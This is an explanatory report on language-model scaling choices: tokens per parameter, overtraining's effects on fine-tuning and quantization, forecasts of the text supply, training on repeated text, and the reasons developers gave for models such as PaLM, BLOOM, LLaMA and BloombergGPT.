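Springer and colleagues argue that long training makes a model more sensitive to any change in its parameters. They trained models with 15 million to 90 million parameters on up to 128 billion tokens, then added random noise to the parameters. The same amount of noise did more damage to models that had been trained for longer, and eventually the growing damage outweighed the benefit of more text. Fine-tuning had a similar effect. Smaller fine-tuning steps reduced the damage but sometimes left the model worse at the new task.

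Springer and colleagues acknowledge a confounding factor in the OLMo-1B comparison. All the copies came from one training run, so the later ones had a lower learning rate as well as more training. Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026), in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, argue that the falling learning rate is the main cause. As the rate falls, the model settles into a "sharper" region, where a small change in the parameters raises the loss steeply, and fine-tuning then erases more of what the model knew. In experiments on four 1-billion-parameter models, they found that fine-tuning with a lower learning rate preserved more general ability, even when every version had learned the new task equally well.

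Developers could therefore avoid some of the damage by not reducing the learning rate. Yano, Kiyono and colleagues (2026) tested this on models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters in *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning*. After pre-training, the models' losses were 0.071 and 0.127 higher than those of the best models trained with a falling rate, but after fine-tuning they scored 0.3 and 1.1 points higher. They report that the advantage also holds for overtrained models.

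An increase of 0.127 in loss is considerable. By the corrected Chinchilla formula, training a 7-billion-parameter model on 286 tokens per parameter instead of 20 lowers its loss by slightly less than that, though losses on different text are only roughly comparable. A developer who chooses a ratio by pre-training loss alone could therefore pick the wrong model.

*Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) proposes other changes to pre-training. In models with 60 million parameters trained on 192 billion tokens, both an optimizer designed to avoid sharp regions and a higher peak learning rate reduced sharpness.

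The learning rate may not be the whole explanation. In their small experiments, Springer and colleagues reduced it to zero in every run, and sensitivity still rose with the number of tokens. The practical effect seems limited. When Roberts and colleagues fine-tuned their models on three of the public benchmarks, the best ratio fell somewhat but stayed far above 20.

Overtraining also reduces what a developer gains by continuing to pre-train a finished model on new text, for example to specialise it in code or mathematics. Liew and Kato (2025), in *Reusing Overtrained Language Models Saturates Scaling*, measured this in more than 450 runs. They describe the final loss with the formula:

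L = A × D₁^(−α₁) × D₂^(−α₂ + α₃ log D₁) + E

D₁ is the number of tokens in the original training and D₂ is the number in the additional training. A larger D₁ gives the model a better start, but it also brings the exponent of D₂ closer to zero, so each additional token helps less. A developer who plans a lot of additional training may do better to start from a model trained on fewer tokens, or from scratch.

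### Storing parameters in fewer bits

Developers usually train with 16 bits per parameter and often round the parameters to 8 or 4 bits before running the model. This rounding, called quantization, saves memory and speeds up text generation, because a chip spends much of its time loading parameters. Going from 16 bits to 4 shrinks the parameters of a 7-billion-parameter model from 14 gigabytes to 3.5.

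Kumar, Ankner and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Precision*, found that overtrained models lose more quality from rounding. From 465 training runs, mostly with models of 30 million to 220 million parameters, they estimated that the increase in loss is proportional to:

(D^0.51 / N^0.34) × e^(−P/0.59)

where P is the number of bits. For a model of a given size, ten times as many training tokens make the damage about 3.2 times as large. Removing one bit makes it about 5.4 times as large. Past some point, more training leaves the rounded model worse, because the damage from rounding grows faster than the unrounded model improves.

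This matters more at lower precision. Kumar and colleagues calculate that at 8 bits, a developer would need an unrealistic amount of text to reach the point where more training does harm. The effect becomes noticeable at around 5 bits for models trained on far more than 1,000 tokens per parameter, and below 5 bits it dominates. The objection therefore doesn't affect the cost estimates of Sardana and colleagues, which assume 8-bit storage without any loss of quality, but it might affect a plan to serve a heavily overtrained model at 3 or 4 bits.

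Catalan-Tatjer, Ajroldi and Geiping (2025), in *Training Dynamics Impact Post-Training Quantization Robustness*, dispute the cause. They rounded saved copies of six families of open models, with up to 32 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens. In SmolLM3, which has 3 billion parameters, the damage from 4-bit rounding rose early in training and then stayed roughly constant for about 10 trillion tokens. It rose sharply only when the developers began to lower the learning rate.

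They also trained a 160-million-parameter model in separate runs of about 10 billion to 100 billion tokens, lowering the learning rate at the end of each. The damage was similar in every run, but it rose with the number of tokens under the gradually falling schedule that Kumar and colleagues had used. With a constant rate followed by a short decline, the damage rose more slowly in a 70-million-parameter model and not at all in the 160-million-parameter one.

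Kumar and colleagues had tried a different learning-rate schedule and still found that more training text increased the damage, but that schedule also lowered the rate throughout most of the run. The newer evidence is stronger because it separates the effect of training length from that of the declining learning rate and includes much larger models. In the newer experiments, higher learning rates reduced the damage, as did averaging the parameters of several saved copies of a model.

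### Erdil's explanation for smaller models

Erdil argued in December 2024 that demand for inference was a major reason leading models had become smaller since GPT-4. On this account, until March 2023 developers aimed to reach a given level of ability with the least training compute, which under both the 2020 scaling law and Chinchilla's meant building larger models as their budgets grew. ChatGPT and GPT-4 then attracted far more users than developers had expected. Once inference made up much of their spending, training smaller models for longer saved money.

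Demand after GPT-4 can explain why overtraining spread to larger models in 2024, but not why it began earlier. Erdil's clearest example is Llama 3-70B, which Meta trained on about seven times as many tokens per parameter as Llama 2-70B, a model of the same size. But LLaMA-7B, trained on 143 tokens per parameter, came out the month before GPT-4, and Meta was already citing inference costs as a reason for its design.

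Erdil also names several other causes besides the correction to the scaling law:

- **Distillation** means training a small model to imitate a large one. The small model can learn from text that the large one wrote, or from the probabilities that the large one gave to every possible next token. Erdil thinks that OpenAI and Anthropic probably made GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet this way.
- **Reasoning** before answering uses more tokens. A model might write ten tokens of reasoning for each token the user sees, which makes fast, cheap generation more valuable.
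- **Synthetic data**, or text that models generate for training, gives developers another way to spend compute. They can put more of it into producing each training token without building a larger model.

Reasoning strengthens the case for overtraining because it multiplies the tokens served. In the calculation for Llama 2-7B's loss, going from 1 trillion to 10 trillion served tokens raises the best ratio from 58 to about 290. Distillation and synthetic data, by contrast, make the ratio less informative, because 6ND omits the compute that went into the larger model and the compute that generated the text. Much of a small model's quality may therefore come from training that its own token count leaves out.

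Erdil could only estimate the sizes of the closed models, and the proposed causes rest on a judgement about what developers were trying to do. No published data show how much each cause contributed.

### Did models start growing again?

Erdil expected models to stop shrinking because the correction to the scaling law could happen only once, demand would probably grow more slowly than it had after GPT-4, and better chips would make larger models affordable. Erdil also argued that larger models gain more from additional inference compute, since small ones may lose coherence over long texts or miss the complex patterns that hard problems require. The experiments of Roberts and colleagues favour small models, but they hardly test this argument because they used short questions and models with fewer than 1 billion parameters.

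In the article, Erdil put the probability at about 80 per cent that most next-generation models, expected in the first half of 2025, would have more parameters than GPT-4. Erdil also thought it about 60 per cent likely that the largest leading models would grow by less than a factor of ten in the three years after that.

As of late 2026, nobody outside OpenAI and Anthropic can check the 80 per cent forecast, because the companies have not published the sizes of the models that followed. The 60 per cent forecast runs until about 2028.

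Open-weight models have grown in total parameters but not in computation per token. LongCat-2.0 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, both from 2026, have about four times as many parameters as Llama 3.1-405B and slightly fewer than Erdil's estimate for GPT-4. Because they are mixture-of-experts models, they need only about an eighth as many operations per token as Llama 3.1-405B.

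## Did the supply of text limit or drive the shift?

The supply of text did not drive the rise in tokens per parameter. DeepMind used the same dataset to train Gopher on 1.1 tokens per parameter and Chinchilla on 20, and OpenAI used only about half of the distinct text it had collected for GPT-3. Larger collections did make high ratios easier to reach in 2023, especially for developers who had no private dataset. Running out of text became a common worry only after the Chinchilla study, because its ratio implied that larger models would need far more text than anyone had collected.

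### What scarcity and growth would predict

A developer who is short of text can use more compute only by enlarging the model or repeating the text. Enlarging the model lowers tokens per parameter, so scarcity might explain the low ratios of 2020 and 2021. It cannot by itself explain why the ratios rose. If scarcity kept the ratios low, developers should have used nearly all the text they had.

A growing supply of text allows higher ratios of tokens to parameters but doesn't require them, since developers can leave text unused. If the growing supply was the main cause of the shift, the high ratios of 2023 should have depended on text that developers could not have used in 2021.

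### How much text developers had

The table lists the main datasets of the period. The fourth column shows the largest model that could train on each dataset at 20 tokens per parameter without repeating text.

| Dataset | Date | Size (billions of tokens) | Largest model at 20 tokens per parameter (billions) | Models and tokens processed (billions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3's mixture | May 2020 | 499 | 25 | GPT-3 (300) |
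| The Pile | Jan 2021 | about 340 | 17 | GPT-J (about 400) |
| MassiveText | Dec 2021 | 2,350 | 118 | Gopher (300), Chinchilla (1,400) |
| LaMDA's dataset | Jan 2022 | 2,810 | 141 | LaMDA (168 to 768) |
| LLaMA's dataset | Feb 2023 | about 1,280 | 64 | LLaMA-65B (1,400) |
| RefinedWeb | Jun 2023 | about 5,000 | 250 | Falcon-180B (3,500, partly from other sources) |
| Llama 2's dataset | Jul 2023 | about 2,000 | 100 | Llama 2 (2,000) |

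*The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (Penedo, Malartic and colleagues, 2023) gives the sizes of The Pile and RefinedWeb. The size for LLaMA uses Epoch AI's estimate of 1.09 passes over the data, and the size for Llama 2 assumes one pass. *The Falcon Series of Open Language Models* (2023) gives 1.7 passes for LLaMA, which would make its dataset smaller.

DeepMind was not short of text when it trained Gopher. Rae and colleagues' sampling shares imply that the model was trained on about 28 per cent of the tokens in MassiveWeb, the main collection of web pages, 14 per cent of those in the books and 4 per cent of those in the news articles.

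OpenAI had less text because it had chosen to keep less. Brown and colleagues started with 41 monthly snapshots of Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages, and filtered 45 terabytes of compressed text down to 570 gigabytes. A model trained with GPT-3's compute at 20 tokens per parameter would have needed about a trillion tokens, or two passes over everything OpenAI kept.

Google's PaLM fits the scarcity explanation better, since it processed 780 billion tokens, the full size of its dataset. But Google had assembled 2.81 trillion tokens for LaMDA, which came out three months earlier, so it could probably have trained PaLM on more text.

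Microsoft and Nvidia were closer to a limit on the supply of text. Smith and colleagues built MT-NLG's dataset of about 340 billion tokens from eleven parts of The Pile, two Common Crawl snapshots and two smaller collections. They used roughly 60 per cent of it. The model that could reach the same predicted loss with the least training compute would have needed 950 billion tokens, or nearly three passes through the dataset.

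Scarcity mattered most to developers who relied on public datasets. *The Pile* (2021) describes 825 gibibytes of English text from 22 sources, which the research group EleutherAI released publicly. The other large public English datasets, C4 and OSCAR, were about the same size. Without repetition, any one of them would have provided only about two tokens per parameter for a model as large as GPT-3. Combining them would have helped less than their sizes suggest, because C4, OSCAR and part of The Pile all came from Common Crawl.

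### Making web text usable

Much of the text that developers used in 2023 came from the same archive that OpenAI had used for GPT-3. Many researchers had thought that most web pages were too low in quality to train on without adding books, papers and other curated sources. Penedo and colleagues, who built RefinedWeb for the Technology Innovation Institute's Falcon models, showed that better filtering could largely solve this problem.

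"The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM" (2023) describes filtering a large crawl of the web. Blocking 4.6 million unwanted domains, extracting the main text of the remaining pages and discarding those not in English left 48 per cent of the original documents. Rules against spam, repetition and stray menu text cut the share to 23 per cent, and removing duplicates cut it to a little over a tenth. The remaining text still came to about 5 trillion tokens.

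To test its quality, the Falcon team trained small models with the same design on different datasets. The table gives the average scores that *The Falcon Series of Open Language Models* reports for models with 3 billion parameters, each trained on 60 billion tokens.

| Training text | Average score (%) |
|---|---|
| RefinedWeb | 59.8 |
| C4 | 59.6 |
| The Pile | 57.9 |
| RefinedWeb before filtering and deduplication | 57.4 |

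RefinedWeb's lead over The Pile is probably real, but its lead over C4 is too small to be meaningful. Replacing part of RefinedWeb with books, technical writing or conversations never clearly helped, and scores fell when books or technical writing made up more than half the text. The tests covered only everyday language, so they do not show that web pages could replace curated text for programming.

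A dataset this large was built because the Chinchilla result had raised the estimate of the best ratio of tokens to parameters. Penedo and colleagues calculated that a model of GPT-3's size would need at least 3.5 trillion tokens, and they aimed for 3 to 6 trillion so that they could train models with 40 billion to 200 billion parameters. Falcon-180B was later trained on 3.5 trillion.

### How fast datasets grew

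Epoch AI estimates that language model datasets have grown by a factor of 3.7 a year, in data going back to 2010. The largest datasets have grown more slowly, by a factor of about 2.4 a year from GPT-3's 499 billion tokens in May 2020 to the 36 trillion that Alibaba used for Qwen 3 in April 2025.

The difference between token growth of 2.4 and 3.7 times a year matters for tokens per parameter. Because C = 6ND, the ratio D/N equals 6D²/C, so its growth factor is the square of the token growth factor divided by the compute growth factor. With compute growing fivefold a year, tokens must grow by √5, or about 2.2 times, to keep the ratio constant. If tokens grow 2.4 times a year, the ratio rises by about 15 per cent annually, and if they grow 3.7 times, it almost triples each year.

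The same growth in text can accompany a nearly constant ratio of tokens to parameters or a rapidly rising one, depending on how much compute developers use. A trend in dataset size therefore can't show whether text drove the shift.

### The amount of text Chinchilla called for

Hoffmann and colleagues projected how much text compute-optimal models of various sizes would need. The last column compares their projections with MassiveText, DeepMind's own dataset.

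| Parameters | Training compute (FLOP) | Training tokens (trillions) | Multiple of MassiveText |
|---|---|---|---|
| 175 billion | 3.85 × 10²⁴ | 3.7 | 1.6 |
| 280 billion | 9.90 × 10²⁴ | 5.9 | 2.5 |
| 520 billion | 3.43 × 10²⁵ | 11.0 | 4.7 |
| 1 trillion | 1.27 × 10²⁶ | 21.2 | 9.0 |
| 10 trillion | 1.30 × 10²⁸ | 216.2 | 92 |

The main text of Hoffmann and colleagues' paper gives 4.2 trillion tokens for a model with 175 billion parameters, without explaining why this differs from the other figure. By either figure, a model the size of GPT-3 would have needed more text than DeepMind had. Hoffmann and colleagues called for larger datasets but expected them to help only if the text was high quality.

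In July 2022, the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist made the point more strongly in the essay *chinchilla's wild implications*, arguing that text, not model size, was now limiting language models. The argument relied on DeepMind's loss formula. Under its published constants, limited parameters account for 0.04 of PaLM's loss and limited tokens for 0.19. Making PaLM infinitely large would therefore have lowered its loss by only 0.04. With 300 billion tokens, a model of any size would have a predicted loss of at least 1.941, just above Chinchilla's 1.937.

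The correction to the formula weakens this argument but does not overturn it. With the corrected constants, limited tokens still add more than twice as much to PaLM's predicted loss as limited parameters do, 0.09 compared with 0.04. But a model trained on 300 billion tokens could match Chinchilla's predicted loss if it had about 2.2 trillion parameters, though training it would take nearly seven times as much compute as training Chinchilla.

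The essay also estimated how much good text was left. Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues (2022) summarise the result in *Will we run out of data?* as enough for a compute-optimal model only 1.6 times the size of Chinchilla, or about 112 billion parameters. Falcon-180B passed this size fourteen months after the essay, with nearly the same ratio of tokens to parameters as Chinchilla, so the estimate was too low.

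### Training on the same text more than once

The estimates above assume that a model trains on each document about once. Most developers of large models did this, and some researchers advised against any repetition. In *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023) measured how repetition affects model performance.

"Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models" (2023) describes experiments on more than 400 models with 10 million to 8.7 billion parameters, trained on text from C4 for up to 900 billion tokens and up to 1,500 epochs. One set of runs kept compute and model size fixed and reduced the amount of distinct text, so some models trained once on all the text and others trained many times on a smaller part of it. The paper measures loss on text held out from training, because a model can memorise repeated text without getting better at predicting anything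 else.

Four epochs cost very little. The model with 8.7 billion parameters finished with a loss only 0.5 per cent higher after four passes over 44 billion tokens than after one pass over 178 billion. To describe the effect of further repetition, Muennighoff and colleagues replaced D in the Chinchilla formula with an effective number of tokens:

D′ = U + U × R* × (1 − e^(−R/R*))

U is the number of distinct tokens, R is the number of repetitions after the first pass, and R* is a fitted constant of about 15. The formula gives these values:

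| Passes over the text | Equivalent passes of new text | Average value of each token compared with new text |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.97 | 98% |
| 4 | 3.7 | 93% |
| 8 | 6.6 | 82% |
| 16 | 10.5 | 66% |
| 40 | 14.9 | 37% |

By this formula, a model can gain no more from rereading the same text, however many times, than it would from 16 times as much new text. The formula may overestimate the benefit of many repetitions, since it underestimated the loss of some models trained for 44 epochs, whose loss began to rise partway through training.

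Repetition also changes the best split of compute between parameters and training tokens. Muennighoff and colleagues found that parameters beyond the best number for the distinct text lose value faster than repeated tokens do, so a developer with limited text should put most additional compute into more epochs. They tested this with 25 billion distinct tokens and 9.3 × 10²¹ operations. The Chinchilla formula gave about 8.7 billion parameters and seven epochs, but a model 27 per cent smaller, trained for nearly ten epochs, had a lower loss.

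The smaller model processed about 38 tokens per parameter, compared with about 20 for the larger one. A shortage of text can therefore raise the ratio slightly if repeated tokens are counted, although the number of distinct tokens per parameter stays low.

Galactica, a model for scientific text that Meta released in November 2022, is an early example of deliberate repetition. It has 120 billion parameters and trained for 4.25 epochs on a dataset that Epoch AI puts at about 110 billion tokens. Its estimated compute implies about 450 billion processed tokens, or 3.7 per parameter, and it came out later than any of the low-ratio models in the earlier tables. Its loss on unseen text fell throughout training, and its results on other tasks kept improving. Meta did not train a comparison model on new text, so Galactica alone could not show how much repetition hurt performance. The formula of Muennighoff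 and colleagues implies that repetition did little harm, but that the model should have been much smaller.

These results make scarcity a weaker explanation for the low ratios of 2020 and 2021. Four passes over The Pile would have supplied 1.36 trillion tokens, nearly as many as LLaMA-65B processed. Six passes would have supplied the 2 trillion tokens that Llama 2-7B processed and, by the formula, would have been about as useful as 1.8 trillion new tokens. But developers did not have this evidence in 2021, and the results may not hold for much larger models. Penedo and colleagues cite earlier research suggesting that even a few duplicates could disproportionately harm a model with 175 billion parameters.

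Some developers did fit the model to the text, as Bloomberg did with its 2023 finance model, BloombergGPT.

### Forecasts of when text will run out

Villalobos and colleagues at Epoch AI predicted in 2022 that developers would probably exhaust high-quality text before 2026, with a central estimate of mid-2024. They compared the growth of datasets with that of the stock of text, which they expected to increase by only 4 to 5 per cent a year. They counted text as high-quality if it came from sources that had passed some test of usefulness, such as books, news, scientific papers, Wikipedia and selected web pages, and estimated that there were 4.6 trillion to 17 trillion words of it. They expected lower-quality text to run out between 2030 and 2050.

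In April 2024 Meta released Llama 3, which it had trained on 15 trillion tokens, more than the 2022 estimate's central figure of roughly 10 trillion. Developers could exceed the supposed limit because they were using much more of the web than the estimate had counted.

Two months later, *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2024), a revision of the earlier work, estimated an effective stock of about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. The effective stock allows for both text quality and repeated use. Penedo and colleagues' results on filtered web pages had raised the estimate about fivefold, and Muennighoff and colleagues' results on repetition by a further factor of two to five.

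The new central estimate for using up the stock was 2028, with an 80 per cent interval of 2026 to 2032. One of its two projections assumes the largest expected training budget and 20 tokens per parameter. At that ratio, a budget of 5 × 10²⁸ operations would use about 400 trillion tokens, roughly the amount forecast to be available by then. Higher ratios also contribute to scarcity, because training past the compute-optimal ratio uses up the stock sooner. Developers would exhaust it in 2027 at 100 tokens per parameter and in 2025 at 2,000.

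AI companies could lose access to text even while the total amount of text grows. Jones (2024) reports a sharp increase in the number of websites that block the programs these companies use to collect text (*The AI revolution is running out of data. What can researchers do?*).

### Text use in 2026

Thinking Machines Lab trained Inkling, released in July 2026, on 45 trillion tokens, the largest published count for an open-weight model from that year. That is about 15 per cent of the central estimate of the stock of text, and a little under half of the lower bound. If token counts had grown 2.4 times a year from Llama 3's 15 trillion, they would have reached about 108 trillion by Inkling's release.

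Epoch AI lists a much larger number, 150 trillion tokens, for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b (August 2025). Epoch AI seems to have inferred this number from its compute estimate rather than taken it from a reported count, because it is close to that estimate divided by six times the model's 5.1 billion active parameters.

Since Llama 3, known datasets have grown about 1.6 times a year, more slowly than the earlier trend. If that pace continued from Inkling's 45 trillion tokens, datasets would reach 300 trillion in 2030, or in 2028 at 2.4 times a year. A shortage of good text could explain the slowdown, but so could a decision to use more compute in later stages of training. The developers of the leading closed models may be much closer to the limit.

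### Synthetic data and other sources

Developers can also train on text that models write. In the 2024 version of their paper, Villalobos and colleagues cite a report that OpenAI's models were generating 100 billion words a day, or about 36.5 trillion a year. At that rate, the quantity of text would not limit training.

The quality of synthetic text is harder to ensure, because a model trained repeatedly on the output of earlier models can lose the variety of human writing and produce worse results. Mixing human and generated text reduces the damage. Synthetic data had worked best in mathematics, programming and games, where a program can check an answer before it becomes training data. In 2024, Villalobos and colleagues considered synthetic data one of the most promising responses to scarcity, but were unsure whether it would work as well for ordinary language.

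Private text is another large source. By one estimate, social media platforms and messaging services each hold about a quadrillion tokens. Adding these to the public web would delay running out of text by only about a year and a half, and using private messages would seriously violate people's privacy. Paying people to write seems impractical at the necessary scale. Ten million people writing full time would produce about 70 trillion words a year, at a cost of hundreds of billions of dollars.

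If these sources are not enough, developers could keep the amount of text fixed and build larger models, which would bring tokens per parameter back down. Using a simple model based on the Chinchilla formula, Villalobos and colleagues found that this could improve performance as much as increasing compute about a hundredfold with unlimited text. Beyond that point, adding parameters would bring almost no improvement.

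## What reasons did developers give in 2022 and 2023?

Developers who trained models on about 20 tokens per parameter mostly said that they wanted the best model for their training compute. Meta, which used far more tokens per parameter for its smaller models, cited the cost of inference. Developers who mentioned a shortage of text gave it as the reason they had used fewer tokens than they wanted. These reasons fit the ratios fairly well, but they come from only nine models and model families, and the inference argument comes almost entirely from Meta.

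### Models planned before the Chinchilla paper

Google announced PaLM on 4 April 2022, six days after DeepMind published the Chinchilla paper. Narang and Chowdhery (2022) write in *Pathways Language Model (PaLM)* that Google wanted to learn what abilities appear as models grow and to show that its new Pathways system could train a single model across 6,144 chips. The announcement has the number of parameters in its title but does not include the number of training tokens.

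Narang and Chowdhery mention Chinchilla only for comparison with PaLM. PaLM did better than earlier large models, including Chinchilla, on 28 of 29 English-language tests. Its score on 58 BIG-bench tasks kept rising with model size, and they took the rise as a sign that the gains from scale had not levelled off. A week later, DeepMind (2022) recommended a model with about a quarter of PaLM's parameters for the same compute, which it said would also be cheaper to run.

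Google trained two versions of a smaller, 62-billion-parameter PaLM, one for longer than the other, and *LLaMA*, by Touvron and colleagues, reports benchmark scores for both. The additional training raised the score on HumanEval, a set of programming problems, from 15.9 to 23.7 per cent, close to the full-size PaLM's 26.2. It changed the scores on four tests of common sense and reading by less than a point.

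BigScience, the international research collaboration that developed BLOOM, explained how it chose the model's size in much more detail in *What Language Model to Train if You Have One Million GPU Hours?* (2022). It had 18 weeks on a French public supercomputer and estimated its compute budget at 4,500 petaflop/s-days, about 23 per cent more than GPT-3's. The researchers fitted a scaling law to their own small experiments. They had not matched the learning-rate schedule to the length of each run, and the law was similar to Kaplan and colleagues'. By this law, the best use of the budget was a model with 392 billion parameters trained on 165 billion tokens, or 0.4 tokens per parameter.

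BigScience treated those numbers as the largest model its compute budget allowed and the fewest tokens it should use. It decided on 300 billion to 400 billion tokens so that languages with little text would get enough training. By the formula C = 6ND, the budget then allowed roughly 160 billion to 200 billion parameters. BigScience picked a design with 176 billion, partly because it trained about 3 per cent faster than a deeper alternative.

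The Chinchilla paper came out while BLOOM was training. BigScience had planned to train the model on about 341 billion tokens, the size of its dataset. According to *BLOOM* (2022), BigScience responded to the new scaling law by adding 25 billion repeated tokens, which raised the ratio from 1.9 to 2.1 tokens per parameter. By then, a larger change would have meant starting again with a smaller model.

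The BigScience researchers later calculated that, by Chinchilla's law, BLOOM should have had 50 billion parameters and a trillion training tokens. They thought this would have been difficult because good multilingual text was scarce. A trillion tokens would have taken about three passes over their dataset. Muennighoff and colleagues later found that four passes over the same text worked almost as well as training on new text, although they tested English web pages and not the rarer languages in BLOOM's data. BigScience also had some control over the size of its dataset. It took 38 per cent of the text from a web collection, partly to get enough for a model of BLOOM's size.

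### Inference, scarce text and training efficiency in early 2023

Meta released LLaMA in February 2023 and said it aimed for the best possible performance at several inference budgets. Touvron and colleagues point out that, under Chinchilla's scaling law, a 10-billion-parameter model would be trained on 200 billion tokens, but their 7-billion-parameter model was still improving after a trillion. They also wanted more researchers to be able to use and study the models. LLaMA-13B did better than GPT-3 on most benchmarks and could run on a single GPU.

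This argument explains the smaller LLaMA models better than the largest. Meta trained the versions with 7 billion and 13 billion parameters on 1 trillion tokens, and those with 33 billion and 65 billion on 1.4 trillion, which gives 143, 77, 42 and 22 tokens per parameter. LLaMA-65B is close to Chinchilla's ratio, and Touvron and colleagues say Chinchilla inspired their approach. The two larger models also used about as many tokens as the whole dataset contained, so its size may have determined how many they were trained on. The paper doesn't explain why the two smaller models got less text. A developer concerned only with performance at a given inference cost would have trained them on at least as much as the larger ones.

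A month later, Bloomberg described a model that it had planned from Chinchilla's results. Wu, İrsoy and colleagues (2023), in *BloombergGPT*, started with 1.3 million GPU hours and counted only three-quarters of them, because their memory-saving method repeats part of the computation. They then fitted lines to the figures Hoffmann and colleagues had published for two of their methods.

| | Parameters (billions) | Training tokens (billions) | Tokens per parameter |
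|---|---|---|---|
| Training-curve method | 53.0 | 1,111 | 21 |
| Fixed-compute method | 49.8 | 1,176 | 24 |
| Bloomberg's plan | 50.6 | 709 | 14 |
| BloombergGPT as trained | 50.6 | 569 | 11 |

Bloomberg had about 709 billion tokens, a little over half of them from financial documents. It had no more financial text, and although it could have added more general text, it did not want the financial share to fall below half. Wu and colleagues, who call themselves "data limited", chose the largest model they could train on all their text while keeping about 30 per cent of the compute in reserve for failures and restarts.

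The shortage explains why Bloomberg planned for 14 tokens per parameter instead of 21 or more. The finished model had only 11 because Bloomberg stopped training after about 80 per cent of one pass through the data, when the loss on held-out text was no longer falling. The team had already cut the learning rate three times and added dropout, a technique that randomly switches off parts of the network during training. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that much longer training might still have helped. Their tokenizer also produces fewer tokens than most. OPT's tokenizer would have produced about 18 per cent more from the same text, making the final ratio about 13.

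Cerebras, which makes AI chips, is the clearest case of a developer deliberately choosing about 20 tokens per parameter. Dey, Gosal and colleagues (2023), in *Cerebras-GPT*, trained seven models with 111 million to 13 billion parameters on The Pile, all at that ratio. They wanted the highest accuracy for a given compute budget and an open version of the Chinchilla result, since DeepMind had released neither its models nor its data. They compared their models with Pythia, a family of models that EleutherAI had trained on about 300 billion tokens each. The largest Pythia model, at 25 tokens per parameter, had a loss only 0.3 per cent above the Cerebras trend. The smaller Pythia models had more tokens per parameter, and their losses were further above the trend.

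Those small differences cut both ways. Two of the models used almost the same training compute:

| | Cerebras-GPT 6.7B | Pythia 2.8B |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens per parameter | 20 | 107 |
| Training compute (10²¹ FLOP) | 6.3 | 6.1 |
| Loss on The Pile | 1.704 | 1.720 |
| Average score on seven tests (%) | 51.2 | 51.3 |

The Cerebras model has a slightly lower loss, but the Pythia model does just as well on the tests and takes less compute to run because it has less than half as many parameters. To account for this, Dey and colleagues proposed adding expected inference compute to training compute. They estimated that most of their models would keep their advantage over Pythia only up to about 200 billion served tokens, and advised future open projects to budget for both training and inference. They also thought that LLaMA-13B was probably better than their own 13-billion-parameter model because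 Meta had trained it on four times as many tokens.

### PaLM 2, Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral

Google introduced PaLM 2 in May 2023. Its product page, *PaLM 2*, lists "compute-optimal scaling" first among three improvements over PaLM and describes it as increasing model size and dataset size in proportion to each other. Google says this made the new model smaller than PaLM but better overall, with faster inference and a lower serving cost. Google could improve training efficiency and inference at once because PaLM had been trained on far too few tokens for its size. The page gives no figures, so its description is compatible with the ratio of about 11 tokens per parameter from press reports.

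Meta gave less explanation for Llama 2 in July than it had for LLaMA. Touvron and colleagues write that they trained on 2 trillion tokens because this gave "a good performance–cost trade-off", without saying whether they mean the cost of training, inference or both. They did consider inference when designing the network, and used grouped-query attention in the 34-billion and 70-billion-parameter versions to reduce the data a chip has to load while generating text. They report that the losses of all four models were still falling at the end of training.

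Meta trained all four sizes of Llama 2 on the same 2 trillion tokens, so the number of tokens per parameter ranges from 29 for the largest model to 286 for the smallest. The 7-billion-parameter model took 184,320 GPU hours, less than 6 per cent of the 3.3 million hours for the whole family. Stopping it at 20 tokens per parameter would have saved about 5 per cent of the total and produced a worse model. Once Meta had prepared the text for the 70-billion-parameter version, it had little need to calculate savings at inference to justify using all of it for the smallest.

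Falcon-180B was released in September. In an earlier paper on its training data, Penedo and colleagues based their target for the amount of text on Chinchilla's law, so training efficiency seems to have guided the choice. This is weaker evidence than a stated reason for Falcon-180B would be, because the target was part of a plan for a range of models.

Mistral released Mistral 7B the same month but did not publish the number of training tokens, so nobody outside the company can calculate the ratio and use the model to test the pattern. Epoch AI has no token count for Mistral's next model, Mixtral 8x7B, either.

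### Do the reasons match the ratios?

The table sorts the nine cases by the main reason their developers gave.

| Main reason | Model | Tokens per parameter | What the developer wanted or argued |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training efficiency | Chinchilla | 20 | The best model for Gopher's training compute |
| Training efficiency | Cerebras-GPT | 20 | The highest accuracy for a given compute budget |
| Training efficiency | PaLM 2 | about 11 (press reports) | Model and dataset growing in proportion |
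| Training efficiency | Falcon-180B | 19 | Enough text for a model of GPT-3's size under Chinchilla's law |
| Inference cost | LLaMA | 22 to 143 | The best performance at each inference budget |
| Data supply | BloombergGPT | 11 | The largest model that could train on all the text |
| Other | PaLM | 1.4 | A test of scale and of a new training system |
| Other | BLOOM | 2.1 | Enough text for the rarer languages |
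| Cost, not specified | Llama 2 | 29 to 286 | A good balance of performance and cost |

Some of these labels are debatable. BLOOM could go under data supply, since its token target matched its dataset, and Google presents cheaper inference as one of PaLM 2's advantages. DeepMind also mentioned inference for Chinchilla, but as an added benefit of a model sized for training compute. Llama 2 comes closest to having no stated reason.

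As expected, three of the models trained on about 20 tokens per parameter came from developers that aimed to make the best use of training compute, namely DeepMind, Cerebras and the Technology Innovation Institute. LLaMA-65B is the exception. Meta justified the whole LLaMA family by the cost of inference, but trained this model, the largest of the family, on only 22 tokens per parameter. Meta's flagship of July 2024, Llama 3.1-405B, was trained on 39.

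The agreement is weaker than it looks for models trained on far more than 20 tokens per parameter. LLaMA-7B and LLaMA-13B match, and Llama 2-7B probably does, but all three come from Meta. The table omits the other 2023 models with high ratios, such as Yi-34B at 91, Skywork-13B at 245 and Nemotron-3-8B at 475. Meta repeated the inference argument for Llama 3 in 2024, when *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* also gave easier deployment as a benefit of small models.

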